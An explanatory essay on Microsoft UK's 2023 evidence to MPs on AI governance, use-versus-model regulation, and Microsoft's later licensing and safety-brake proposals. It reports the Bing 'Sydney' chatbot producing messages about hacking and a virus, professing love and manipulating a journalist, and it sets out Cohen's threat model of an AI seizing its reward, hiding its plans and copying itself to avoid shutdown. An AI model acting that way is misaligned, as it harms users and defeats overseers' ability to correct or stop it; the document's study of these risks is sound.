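# Hugh Milward's 2023 evidence to MPs on governing AI, and Microsoft's position since

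## What was the February 2023 hearing, and what was Microsoft asked about its products?

On Wednesday 22 February 2023 Hugh Milward, Microsoft UK's general manager for corporate, external and legal affairs, gave oral evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. He appeared at the second session of the committee's inquiry into the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). The inquiry ran from 20 October 2022 to 28 May 2024, according to its official page, UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*. The government had not yet published its white paper on AI regulation, which followed in March 2023, or announced the international AI Safety Summit it hosted at Bletchley Park that November.

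A select committee is a group of backbench MPs from several parties who examine the work of government. It can call witnesses, take written evidence and publish recommendations, to which the government replies by convention. It cannot pass a law, fine a company or order a product off the market. In its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), the committee (by then the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee) described its job as examining the spending, administration and policy of the department of the same name. The MPs were not regulators, but they could press Milward in public and then try to persuade ministers.

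Milward's panel answered Q97 to Q143 in the transcript, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Aaron Bell, a Conservative MP, took the chair because the regular chairman, Greg Clark, was busy with a bill of his own. Bell introduced Milward as having a background in politics and reputation management. Milward appeared with Jen Gennai, who had founded and led Google's responsible innovation team, and Adrian Joseph, chief data and AI officer of the telecoms group BT and a member of the AI Council that advised the government. Two computer scientists, Wendy Hall of Southampton and Nigel Shadbolt of Oxford, formed a second panel.

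### The products and the policy in February 2023

The session took place amid interest in ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI, a San Francisco company, had released in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, and it can answer questions or write essays in passable prose. Bell remarked that people had already used it to write speeches for the Commons. In its notice of the hearing, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), the committee also pointed to Microsoft's announcement, a month earlier, of a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI.

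On 7 February, fifteen days before the hearing, Microsoft launched a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot built in. Microsoft (2023) called this a limited preview. Anyone could try sample queries, but people had to join a waiting list for full access, and the company planned to extend the preview to millions of people within weeks. At the hearing, Milward referred to "ChatGPT" in Bing, but Bing ran on a newer OpenAI model, which Microsoft described as more powerful than ChatGPT and customised for search.

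Britain had no law specific to AI. The government had outlined its plan in a July 2022 policy paper. Sectoral regulators, such as the Financial Conduct Authority for finance, Ofcom for communications and the Information Commissioner's Office for data protection, would use their existing powers. Hall told the committee at Q171 that this approach was based on principles and the context in which AI is deployed, and that it differed greatly from the European Union's AI Act, then a draft. Joseph praised it at Q110 for avoiding heavy regulatory machinery. The MPs had opened their inquiry to scrutinise this "pro-innovation" framework, as Computer Weekly reported in *MPs warned of AI arms race to the bottom*.

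Milward wanted use regulation, which means rules on what an AI system may be used for and how it is deployed, whatever the underlying technology. Model regulation means rules on the AI model itself, such as testing, disclosure or licensing before release. Milward steered several questions about Microsoft's own products towards use regulation.

### Why Microsoft backed OpenAI

At Q100 Bell asked why Microsoft had put billions into OpenAI. Milward answered that the two companies had the same values, and that OpenAI would do best as "a sort of independent organisation", with Microsoft's support but without the bureaucracy of a big company. Microsoft could build OpenAI's models into Word, Excel and its cloud service, Azure. At Q132 he told the Labour MP Dawn Butler that Microsoft did not own OpenAI and that OpenAI ran its own testing.

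Reports of the deal made OpenAI look less independent. Fortune (2023) wrote in January that OpenAI would effectively hand control of itself to Microsoft until it had earned enough to repay the investment and more. Milward was right that Microsoft had not acquired the company, and "control" overstated Microsoft's power, at least over the board. When OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft heard of it only moments beforehand. The corporate structure hardly matters for Bing, though, because Microsoft decided when to release the model to the public and was responsible for testing its own product.

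### The journalist's conversation with Bing

At Q101, Bell asked Milward whether anything about the public's use of ChatGPT had concerned him. Milward brought up a journalist who had "spent a bit of time chatting to the service". He did not name the journalist, but he almost certainly meant Kevin Roose, a New York Times technology columnist whose article had come out six days earlier.

Roose (2023), in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, described a two-hour exchange on the evening of 14 February. He introduced Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the hidden part of a personality, and urged the chatbot to answer with as little filtering as possible. Under the code name Sydney, the chatbot produced messages about hacking computers and spreading misinformation, and one about engineering a deadly virus, which a safety filter appeared to delete at once. Later it generated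 declarations of love for Roose and repeated claims that his marriage was unhappy. Roose acknowledged that he had pushed the system on purpose, that most people would not, and that such models only guess at suitable text, but he still concluded that it was not ready for human contact. Other testers also had trouble. According to WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'*, Bing's output likened a technology reporter named O'Brien to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin.

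At Q102, Bell asked Milward whether it concerned him that this was possible and whether he had been aware that it could happen. Milward accepted that such issues "were concerning" but did not answer the second question. He defended the way Microsoft releases products, arguing that the company could not build something in secret and then launch it, because it would get it wrong. It had to let some people use the product, watch what happened and correct faults almost in real time. Without those users, he said, it would have learned nothing. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had already told Roose much the same, calling such things "impossible to discover in the lab". At Q106, Gennai agreed that a company sees how people will really use a product only after it is released.

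Microsoft did move fast, as Milward told the MPs. Its post on the first week of testing, *The new Bing & Edge*, reported that chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's prompts. On 17 February, the day after Roose's article, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply, and began clearing the context after each session. The daily limit rose to 60 within days and reached 100 on 24 February, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023). Limiting the length of chats was a sensible stopgap because it kept users away from the conditions in which the fault appeared, but it did not repair the model.

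Milward's claim that Microsoft could learn only by letting people use the product is awkward because people had been using an earlier version for two years, and one of them had complained. Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, reported that Deepa Gupta, a user in India, had posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before the Bing launch. Gupta quoted abusive replies from a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney, including the phrase in Mollman's title and a warning that nobody would believe a complaint. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was the code name of a chat feature, based on earlier models, that it had begun testing in India in late 2020.

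Microsoft does not seem to have acted on the complaint. Semafor reported that the customer service representative on the forum did not appear to know what the users were talking about. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive responsible for web services, at first wrote that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", but later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. The AI researcher Gary Marcus had written about the forum post the day before the hearing, but no MP asked Milward about it. If one had, he could truthfully have replied that the Indian test proved his point, because outside users found the fault. But a company learns from an early release only if somebody reads the reports, and Microsoft launched to a much larger audience while the users' report was still on its forum.

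Another question is how much Microsoft could have found before release. Gennai told the MPs at Q107 that Google's staff deliberately try to break a product before release, and that users then add to what the staff have found. Microsoft had reason to do the same, because it had withdrawn an earlier chatbot, Tay, in 2016 after less than a day of racist and sexist posts. Microsoft has since written that it and OpenAI created a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review the most capable models before release, and that the board reviewed GPT-4. But people who were at OpenAI at the time have said that Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. The Wall Street Journal also reported, according to The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, that OpenAI had cautioned Microsoft against rushing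 an unreleased version of GPT-4 into the search engine, because it might take time to reduce the inaccurate and strange responses. If that report is right, OpenAI had foreseen roughly this failure.

Even so, starting with a small preview is plainly better than launching to everyone at once, and the worst result of the Bing preview was that some users were badly unsettled. Milward's argument works best where early mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, as they were with Bing.

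### Source references, testers and privacy

Bell then raised political bias, suggesting at Q104 that Microsoft would face the problems Facebook had faced over political advertising. Milward agreed and offered as a remedy a feature of the new Bing, which gives each statement in an answer a small number that links to its source. He thought seeing the sources was essential for the public and just as useful inside government, where a civil servant might want to trace an answer to a clause in a bill.

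The references help readers check an answer, and early testers liked them, but they do not make the answer correct. In the same post on the first week, Microsoft admitted to difficulties with live sports scores and planned to give the model four times as much source data for queries about figures in financial reports. References also do little about bias, since a slanted selection of sources can contain accurate numbers.

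Butler asked who the testers were. Milward said at Q131 that testing started with engineers and widened to volunteers among Microsoft's staff, then to members of the public who signed up, whom the company admitted in small but growing numbers. At Q133 she asked whether Microsoft made sure that these people were diverse. "That is a good question," he replied. "I actually don't know the answer to that." Bell suggested that he write to the committee about it.

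The question was brief but a good one, because a company that relies on users to expose faults will mostly learn about the faults those users run into, and people who volunteer to preview a search engine are unlikely to resemble the population at large. Microsoft had already published one relevant fact, that its testers came from more than 169 countries. That seems inconsistent with Milward's statement at Q101 that the company shared its latest developments "with just a few people", and it doesn't show the testers' age, sex, ethnicity or disability.

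No letter from Milward has turned up. UK Parliament lists only two items of correspondence for the inquiry, both from November 2023 and both between the committee's chair and the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology. Microsoft may have answered privately or in written evidence, so the lack of a letter does not prove that he never replied.

The last product question, at Q136, was about privacy. Bell asked whether Microsoft's workers could read what people typed into the chatbot. Milward answered about corporate customers, saying that Vodafone's data stays separate from that of Lloyds and that neither company's system learns from the other's. Bell said he had meant individuals, and asked at Q137 whether their conversations with Bing were secure and encrypted so that staff could not read them. "Search isn't encrypted," Milward said. Bell concluded that workers could read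 a user's search history. Milward did not quite confirm this, but repeated that a search engine was not an encrypted or secure service.

The exchange did not distinguish between protecting a query on its way to Microsoft and controlling who can read it once it arrives. Encryption can do the first while leaving the company able to read the query, and Milward was presumably talking about the second. Whether an employee can open a particular person's history depends on the company's internal permissions and on whether it logs who looks. Bell did not ask about those, and Milward did not volunteer anything. The omission matters more for a chatbot than for ordinary search because people tell chatbots things at length, as Roose's two hours with Bing had just shown.

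## Why did Milward want Parliament to regulate uses of AI instead of AI itself?

Milward's case for regulating uses of AI is spread across five answers in the transcript from the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, starting at Q103, when Bell asked about political bias in chatbots. He held that the same technology has good and bad uses, and that restricting the technology would lose the good ones. He also argued that Britain can control how people use AI within its borders but not how other countries build it, and that a rule on use will still apply when somebody builds a better system. The Independent's *Strong UK regulation of AI will protect the public, MPs told* reported that BT, Google and Microsoft all urged the committee to focus on how people use the technology.

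### Facial recognition

At Q120 the Labour MP Graham Stringer asked whether Milward worried about China using Microsoft's AI to repress the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the west of the country. Milward said he did, and turned to facial recognition. He said the same technology could spot a cancer in a scan, recognise a missing child, identify a military target or pick out citizens a regime wants to round up. By restricting uses rather than the technology, Parliament could forbid the surveillance without depriving patients of the cancer scans.

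The cancer example only loosely supports regulating uses of AI instead of AI itself. Software that finds tumours and software that matches faces both rely on image recognition, but developers usually train them on different pictures and sell them as different products, so a country could ban face matching and still use AI on cancer scans. The missing child and the wanted dissident are better examples, because one system running on the same cameras can search for either.

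Milward moved from what Parliament should regulate to what Microsoft would license. He said the company could refuse a customer one use of a technology while permitting another, and had done so. That may be good practice, but Microsoft can rewrite its contracts, and competitors don't have to copy them. Gennai, who agreed with him about use, added that Google's limits also apply while its engineers are still developing a technology.

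### Products built in China

At Q119, just before the Uyghur question, Stringer asked how concerned he should be about the release of AI products in China. Milward answered that democratic countries had to stay ahead, so Britain should not hold back AI development in places with good values. He added that Britain has no say in how a Chinese company builds its AI, but anyone using that AI in Britain would have to follow British principles, so people here could worry less about where it came from.

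He was right about jurisdiction, but that is not a reason to regulate uses of AI instead of models. Countries routinely make foreign manufacturers meet technical standards before selling their products, as Britain does with cars and medicines. Parliament could similarly require a Chinese developer to submit test results before offering a chatbot to British customers.

Milward would have done better to talk about enforcement. A British hospital or police force has an address and a regulator. The developer of a model that anybody can download may have no British office and no interest in British customers, in which case the user is the only person a British court can reach. Regulating uses still gives little protection against somebody overseas who uses AI to defraud people in Britain, and neither British rules on uses nor British rules on models would help the Uyghurs.

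### The Model T and the Bugatti Veyron

At Q138, Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative MP, compared some AI systems to a Model T Ford, which she could probably take apart with a spanner, and others to a Bugatti Veyron. She asked whether the witnesses expected the same regulation for both. Milward replied at Q140 that, if Britain regulated in the right way, there would be no difference between the Model T, the Veyron and any faster car that came later, because the law would cover the use of the AI.

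Regulating uses is an attractive idea because Parliament can take years to pass a law, while developers release new models every few months. A rule on how AI is used could still apply to models released after it passed, just as a speed limit applies to new cars.

But the law regulates cars as well as how people drive them. Manufacturers need approval for brakes, lights, emissions and the like before they can sell a new model, and speed limits are not treated as a substitute for good brakes. Milward could answer that such standards often set a result, such as a stopping distance, and leave the engineering to the manufacturer, so they too can outlast a change in technology. That is a good reason to write rules about results, but not to leave the car itself unregulated.

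Shadbolt, on the second panel, told the committee at Q152 that aircraft software goes through extraordinary testing to make sure it behaves as expected. He did not want that for every AI system, but he thought Britain should consider how to institutionalise such testing. Milward could accept this and keep most of his position, because the test depends on the software's use, which is flying an aeroplane. A large language model is a harder case, since its developer does not sell it for a single job and cannot test every use.

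Hall proposed auditing as a response to that difficulty. She said regulators could not wait for researchers to work out how to explain these systems, but auditors could test them and simulate them in different environments. She also wanted citizens' groups through which people could report bias without the press treating them as whistleblowers. An audit examines both the system and the customer's purpose, so it does not fall wholly on either side of Milward's distinction between AI and its uses.

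### Design, and who is responsible for it

Milward himself had trouble keeping to the distinction. In an exchange with Butler about bias at Q128, he said that social media companies could never solve the problem by hiring more content moderators unless they also solved it "at the algorithmic level", so both design and use had to be addressed. He also called for guardrails around the development of AI at Q134, and for principles on how an algorithm operates as well as on its use at Q141.

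At Q129, Butler asked whether there was a case for not allowing organisations to regulate themselves, since social media companies had promised to do so and it had not worked. Milward replied that the need was to regulate the use of AI rather than the AI itself. Butler said he had made that point very well and moved on.

This did not answer her question. If bad design causes harm and the law covers only use, the company alone decides what counts as good design, so it regulates itself on the part Milward had just called essential. In his own example, people use social media to read posts, which hardly anyone wants to forbid, and the harm he had in mind comes from how the company's algorithm selects those posts. Roose, similarly, was only chatting to a chatbot. The committee had also heard a month earlier, as Computer Weekly reported, that big companies were willing to drop safeguards to keep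 up with their competitors.

Milward's best reply is that rules on use put pressure on designers. If a bank is liable for discriminatory lending, it will not want a model that discriminates, and the supplier will have to fix the model or lose the sale. Gennai gave some support for this at Q140, when she said Google had learned from existing privacy and discrimination law when it wrote its internal rules. The pressure works when the harm is visible and the customer can check the product or buy another one.

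Milward twice described Microsoft as a maker of Lego blocks that other companies build into their own products (Q97 and Q114). If Parliament regulated only uses of AI, those companies would carry most of the legal risk for components they did not design and may be unable to inspect. That plainly suits Microsoft. The approach still has some merit, because a hospital knows its patients better than Microsoft does, and Microsoft would be responsible for its own uses of AI, including Bing.

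### The European draft

Milward thought Britain was already getting regulation right. At Q143 he said the country was probably taking the most progressive steps anywhere and should double down on them. The white paper had not yet come out, so he was praising the government's plans more than its results. In Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Kanishka Narayan still listed "robust regulation at the point of use" among the government's priorities in May 2026, alongside the testing body now called the AI Security Institute.

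Milward said the measures the European Union was considering would stifle innovation without solving the problems they were aimed at (Q134), and he called the EU "a model of how not to do it" (Q143). He did not name any provision he objected to, and no MP asked him for one.

That was a missed opportunity, because the EU's draft AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021, did much of what he was recommending. According to the Library of Congress' *European Union* (2021), it would ban certain harmful practices, impose mandatory requirements on high-risk systems and apply transparency rules to some low-risk ones. In *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Madiega (2023) wrote that the framework focused on "the specific utilisation of AI systems" and defined AI in technology-neutral terms. The draft also dealt with Milward's main example in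 the way he wanted, by barring police from using live facial recognition in public places except for purposes such as searching for missing children.

The draft had also already addressed his argument about China. Davis Wright Tremaine's *European Commission Proposes Sweeping New Regulatory Schema for "High-Risk" AI Systems* (2021) explained that the draft covered providers outside the EU if people inside the EU used their systems' output, so that companies could not escape the rules by moving abroad.

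The EU's draft AI Act went beyond regulating uses in some respects. The version that member states agreed in December 2022 required providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, test that a system performed as intended and make human oversight possible, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including quality of service requirements*. These duties concern design, though a risky use triggers them. The member states also added a part on general-purpose AI, which people can use for many different purposes, according to Digital Policy Alert's entry on the local operations requirement. This was a step towards regulating models, and it covered the kind of technology that Microsoft was building into its products.

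Someone defending Milward could start there and add that the draft was one large statute for the whole economy. Shadbolt told the MPs at Q171 that he preferred Britain's tradition of legislating against harms over "omnibus" laws that try to anticipate them, particularly when nobody understands what a new technology will do. The member states had narrowed the definition of AI and made the text friendlier to business, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022). Even so, the employers' group BusinessEurope (2022) remained "gravely troubled" that the Act would limit the uptake of AI. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, so the final law could have been lighter or heavier. Milward therefore had reasons to dislike the draft, but it was a poor example of regulating AI instead of its uses.

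Joseph was more careful than Milward. He supported Britain's sector-by-sector plans as the right model "for now", but said at Q143 that some elements of the EU's approach were worth looking at and that he would not rule them all out. At Q141 he had asked for a framework that made clear which risks were unacceptable, along with principles for all sectors and a compendium of use cases. "Unacceptable" is also the EU draft's name for its top category of risk. Joseph was in effect suggesting that Britain could keep its existing regulators and borrow the EU's risk categories, which seems more useful than Milward's blanket rejection.

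### Mary Warnock and the embryologists

At Q135 Stephen Metcalfe, another Conservative, asked about dangers fifty years away, including an AI that decides people are in its way. Milward recommended the example of Mary Warnock, a philosopher who had led an inquiry into human embryology. He dated her principles to "'89 or thereabouts" and considered them as relevant as ever. He said they had worked because they did not try to solve specific technological problems, and that they had guided the science without crushing innovation.

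Milward got the date wrong. The government set up Warnock's inquiry in July 1982 and published its report on 18 July 1984, according to Hansard (1984). That error is harmless, but he also left out what the inquiry led to, which matters much more.

*Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence* (Hammond-Browning, 2015) recounts that the committee wanted licences for anybody handling human embryos, criminal penalties for unauthorised use and a fourteen-day limit on keeping an embryo alive. Parliament followed these recommendations closely. Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, nobody may create, keep or use an embryo outside the body without a licence. The Act established a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), to grant licences and arrange inspections, normally once a year. Working without a licence can lead to up to two years in prison, and doing something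 that no licence can permit, such as keeping an embryo beyond the limit, can lead to up to ten. Doctors and embryo researchers cannot chair the HFEA and must fill fewer than half of its ordinary seats.

An equivalent law for AI would be a licensing regime, in which a developer needs official permission to train or deploy certain models. A company would have to name the project, the premises and the person in charge, admit inspectors, and stop at a fixed point however promising the work. Such a law would regulate the models themselves, far more strictly than the EU draft. Milward was arguing against regulating models, but no MP pointed out that his precedent supported it.

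Milward could reply that the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* controls use as well. A research licence covers one project, which must serve a listed purpose, such as treating infertility or learning why miscarriages happen. He could also point out that some of the Act's wording became outdated. It originally defined an embryo by completed fertilisation, but cloning can produce an embryo without fertilisation. In 2001 Parliament passed a separate law against placing such an embryo in a woman, and the Act as amended now covers any process capable of producing an embryo. This history favours broad drafting, but the fourteen-day limit is very specific and is still in force.

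Milward could make a better argument if he stopped relying on Warnock. Parliament controlled the creation of embryos because many people believed that the embryo itself deserved protection. Few MPs would say that of a language model, so there is little reason to require a licence to make one unless it could be dangerous before anyone had chosen a use for it.

Opinion mostly supports Milward's view that the principles are "as relevant today". Cave, in *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)*, concluded that the report had stood the test of time and offered a model for other ethically charged science. The regulator, the HFEA, is less content. In its *House of Lords debate* (2026), it found much of the Act still fit for purpose but complained that it could not fine clinics or deal properly with fertility services sold online. It has also recommended extending the fourteen-day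 limit, because researchers can increasingly keep embryos alive for longer. Milward told the MPs that principles for AI would need regular review, which was sensible advice given that Parliament has not amended the embryology Act since 2008.

Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, has since drawn a different lesson from Warnock, one closer to what happened in the 1980s. In a January 2026 speech, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), she said that Warnock had settled what scientists ought to do, whereas the AI Security Institute only finds out what models can do. She wanted ethicists, philosophers and social scientists to help decide what advanced AI should do, and then wanted the result put into law.

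### Would stricter rules drive business away?

When Metcalfe asked Milward at Q143 for one request to the government, he warned, without giving figures, that Britain risked becoming "business unfriendly" and that international investors increasingly saw it as a tough place to be regulated.

His own precedent gives some reason to doubt that strict rules and innovation conflict. In February 1985, as Hammond-Browning relates, MPs voted by 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill, which would have stopped research on embryos. The bill did not become law, and five years later Parliament allowed the research under licence. Scientists had campaigned hard in the meantime, but the promise of strict oversight probably made it easier for doubtful MPs to agree. IVF then grew under the licensing system, from just over 6,000 patients in 1991 to more than 52,000 in 2023 by the HFEA's count, and most clinics are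 now private businesses. ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) similarly argues that much of the hoped-for innovation in medical AI cannot happen without institutions that people trust to regulate and evaluate it.

None of this proves that licences caused the growth. Milward's worry about investors also applies more to AI than it would have to IVF, because a company can train a model in another country and sell it here, while a fertility clinic has to be near its patients.

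## What did Milward and Microsoft say about frontier risk and the Bletchley summit?

Towards the end of the first panel's evidence in February, Katherine Fletcher asked about "long-term planning algorithms" that would be smarter than people (Q141). She thought her car comparison did not cover them. She suggested that such a system, given a mission, might decide that the best way to achieve it was to remove all the cows, or all the humans, from the planet. She asked whether anyone could stop it without unplugging every server in the world, and whether regulators should treat it differently from other AI.

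At Q142 she gave the example of people asking an algorithm to cure climate change. It identifies cows as a major cause and gets rid of them through the internet-connected factories that make their feed, without anyone realising. This is a hard case for regulating AI by its uses, because using AI against climate change is lawful and nobody would want to ban it. The harm comes from how the system pursues that goal.

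### Cohen and Osborne's warning

Fletcher took the idea from Michael Cohen, an Oxford doctoral student in engineering science, and Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor of machine learning, who opened the inquiry's hearings on 25 January 2023. Cohen told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee (Q28) that AI that was better than people at almost every task "could kill everyone".

Cohen compared training AI to training an animal with treats. A dog learns to do whatever brings treats, but if it finds the treat cupboard, it no longer has to obey. A bear would probably just take the bag of treats. Developers train some AI systems in broadly the same way, with a score in place of the treat. A weak system can raise its score only by doing the task. A system powerful enough to seize control of the scoring could score higher that way than it ever could by doing the task, so its algorithm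 would favour doing so. Cohen said it would then put as much energy as it could into keeping that control, leaving none for people.

Osborne gave a simpler example of a goal going wrong. In Paris in 1908, people rewarded a dog with steak for rescuing a child from the Seine. The rescues became suspiciously frequent, and people found that the dog was pushing children in.

Stephen Metcalfe, who found all this unrealistic, asked at Q35 whether people could just pull the plug. Cohen said that they could today, but that a much smarter system would avoid raising any alarm while people could still switch it off, and might copy its code to a machine nobody knew about. For the same reason, he thought a set of tests would do little to rule out a catastrophe.

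The argument depends on a system that can outwit people in the real world, which is far messier than a game of chess. Neither man could say when such a system might exist. Cohen saw a small chance that it would arrive within five years and some chance that it would take more than 60. Osborne nevertheless endorsed everything Cohen had said.

Cohen wanted to regulate only "long-term-planning artificial agents using a learned model of the world". He thought that systems which only predict, or imitate people, did not pose this danger. He wanted to regulate the models themselves, through rules on how developers design their algorithms, because nobody can reliably inspect what a finished model has learned. Osborne wanted rules on uses as well, and at Q3 he recommended judging AI case by case according to its application.

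Fletcher's own remedy was to make the AI aware that it depends on electricity and maintenance. Cohen told her at Q53 that a sufficiently advanced system would become concerned about power failures anyway, because they would stop it achieving its goals. In February she again suggested that people should switch on such a system only if they could either give it a sense of threats to its own existence or turn it off. Those two safeguards conflict, because a system that protects its power supply has a reason to stop people from cutting it, but nobody on Milward's panel pointed this out.

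### "I do not know what a long-term planning algorithm is"

Milward told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that he might not be the best person to answer a question about long-term planning algorithms. He said twice that he did not know what one was, and that it was "certainly not something we are developing at Microsoft". He repeated his point about social media, that an algorithm's design matters as well as its use. He said Parliament should probably deal with the most common problems while "having an eye to the most extreme", and agreed when Fletcher described the latter as "low likelihood but high risk". He wanted Parliament to consider what the extreme circumstances might be and to have a mechanism or principles for preventing them. He added that turning something off was always the last resort.

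Fletcher replied that, according to earlier evidence, a system that smart could not be turned off. Milward said he did not know who would be developing such a thing "in a company like ours".

If Milward did not know what the thing was, he could not rule out that Microsoft was building it. In fairness to him, the term is not standard, and Fletcher had shortened Cohen's definition. The language model in Bing had mainly learned to predict text, which Cohen considered the safer kind of AI. But Fletcher was too generous in accepting that there was perhaps no commercial interest in long-term planning, because a system that could carry out a long project by itself would be worth a great deal. Microsoft's partner OpenAI had said in its 2018 charter that it would try to build highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

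Milward's remark about extreme cases matters more than his unfamiliarity with the term. He accepted that a mechanism was needed to prevent a catastrophe but did not say what it might be. Such a mechanism would have to act on the system before anybody misused it.

Gennai was less worried. She said humans set an AI's objective, choose its data and monitor it, so a system would behave like this only if a human had designed it to. That misses the point of the January evidence, in which people also set the objective but got a result they had not intended, such as the dog in Paris that learned to push children into a river.

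Joseph was not aware of BT working on such models either, but he engaged with the question more than the others did. He said Fletcher's example might belong in the category of unacceptable risk that he wanted the government to define, and that regulators such as the Financial Conduct Authority and Ofcom would need people with new skills. At Q142 he recommended keeping a human in the loop and using other models to check the system's results. When Fletcher asked whether a person could monitor the actions of a system whose reasoning was opaque, Joseph said he thought so. Cohen's worry about a system that conceals its plans would still apply, but a regulator could at least require the monitoring.

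### Licences for models and datacentres

Three months later, on 25 May 2023, Microsoft called for a licensing regime in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which has a foreword by the company's president, Brad Smith. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, and Sam Altman had called for licensing in front of the US Congress the week before. Microsoft endorsed his call and supported a new regulator to run the system.

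The blueprint has five points:

- Build on government safety frameworks, starting with the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.
- Require "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure.
- Give companies legal duties according to which layer of the technology they manage.
- Make AI more transparent, and give academics and non-profits access to it.
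- Form public-private partnerships that use AI against the social problems it brings.

The licences are part of the point about layers. The top layer is applications, the programs people use, such as ChatGPT or Bing Chat. For this layer, Microsoft mostly wanted governments to enforce existing law and give regulators more AI expertise, which is almost the same as Milward's policy. For instance, a bank may not discriminate by race when it grants mortgages, even if it uses AI to make the decision.

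The models are the layer below the applications. A developer would need a licence to train or deploy a "highly capable" model. It would have to notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous abilities, have internal and external experts test it before release, and keep monitoring it afterwards. Microsoft argued that larger models had shown abilities their makers had not predicted, and that society should not rely on developers' "good judgment and self-restraint alone". It suggested using the computing power used in training to decide which models needed a licence. It admitted that this was an imperfect measure and suggested moving to a test of what a model can do.

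The bottom layer is the datacentres, whose operators would also need licences. They would have to meet security standards and, in sensitive cases, know who was using the models they hosted, much as banks must check their customers. They might also have to report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run. This is a practical way to enforce the rules, because a regulator can find a building full of specialised chips more easily than a piece of software. The datacentre Microsoft had built in Iowa for OpenAI contained more than 10,000 advanced graphics processors. The scheme would also suit a company like Microsoft, which already owned such buildings and could afford the compliance costs, although Microsoft said that smaller operators could qualify too.

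### Would the brakes work?

Microsoft took the idea of safety brakes from Elisha Otis, who in 1854 raised a lift above a crowd in New York, cut its cable and let the brake catch it. Under Microsoft's proposal, a government would decide which AI systems controlling things like power grids, water and traffic were risky enough to need a brake. Developers would have to build in a way for the system to detect unintended behaviour and disengage. Operators would test the system regularly and run it only in a licensed datacentre, whose staff could step in if the system's own brake failed.

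The company then asked, much as Fletcher had, whether an AI more capable than humans could override the brakes. It answered that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could evade human oversight and become hard to shut down, and had found that neither was capable enough.

That was reassuring about the models of 2023, but it does not show that a brake would work on a model that could do those things, because such a model, unlike a lift, might look for ways around its brake. Microsoft accepted that more research was necessary and presented licensing as a way to act before the problem arose. Cohen would probably not have been satisfied, since the licences would rely heavily on tests and he doubted that tests could expose a system capable of hiding its intentions. However, a licensing body could still refuse permission for the designs he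 feared, while a regulator with power only over how AI is used could not.

### Microsoft and the summit

The government held the Bletchley summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. On 8 November, Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, explained its timing to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee (by then renamed). GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and he expected companies to release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times that investment. He said even their makers could not predict what those models would be able to do.

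Before the summit, ministers asked leading AI companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Six published replies: Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta. Microsoft (2023) wrote that it and OpenAI had agreed capability thresholds at which their joint safety board would review a model before release. It was also preparing for outside experts to test any highly capable model it might train itself, including for biological and cyber dangers. The government had asked only about voluntary practices, but Microsoft added that it supported "a globally coordinated licensing regime" for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

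At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. They also agreed to a report on the state of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A smaller group of countries, without China, agreed with the companies on what the UK government called "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. Clifford said the state should be involved because companies do not know enough about the worst cyber and biological threats to test for them, and because competition would push them to release models early. He said OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, but had no significant rival at the time.

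The new AI Safety Institute (AISI), which grew out of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, was to test models for Britain. It had no legal power to block a release, so this was not full model regulation. But within nine months of Milward's evidence, the government he had praised for regulating uses of AI was arranging to examine the models themselves.

On 14 November Owen Larter, who ran Microsoft's public policy on responsible AI, praised the summit before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee and called AISI an important step forward (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). When Baroness Harding asked what regulation he wanted, he set out the layered scheme: existing sectoral regulators for applications, and licences for frontier models and for the datacentres that train and run them. He limited the model licences to systems "beyond the capabilities of today's models", so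 no model then on sale would have needed one. In May Microsoft had used GPT-4 to illustrate the class of models it had in mind, but had left the exact threshold open.

Rob Sherman of Meta, sitting beside him, agreed with much of this but questioned the licences. He said that only large companies could cope with advance approval, so it would limit competition. He preferred clear standards for developers to meet and document, with a regulator checking their work afterwards, and agreed with Harding that this resembled auditing company accounts. His objection is serious, particularly as it came from a company big enough to get a licence. But an inspection after release comes too late if the harm cannot be reversed, and Meta had its own reasons to dislike licences, because it gave its Llama models away for others to run and modify. Larter had told the peers that releasing the next generation of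 frontier models in that way might not be appropriate.

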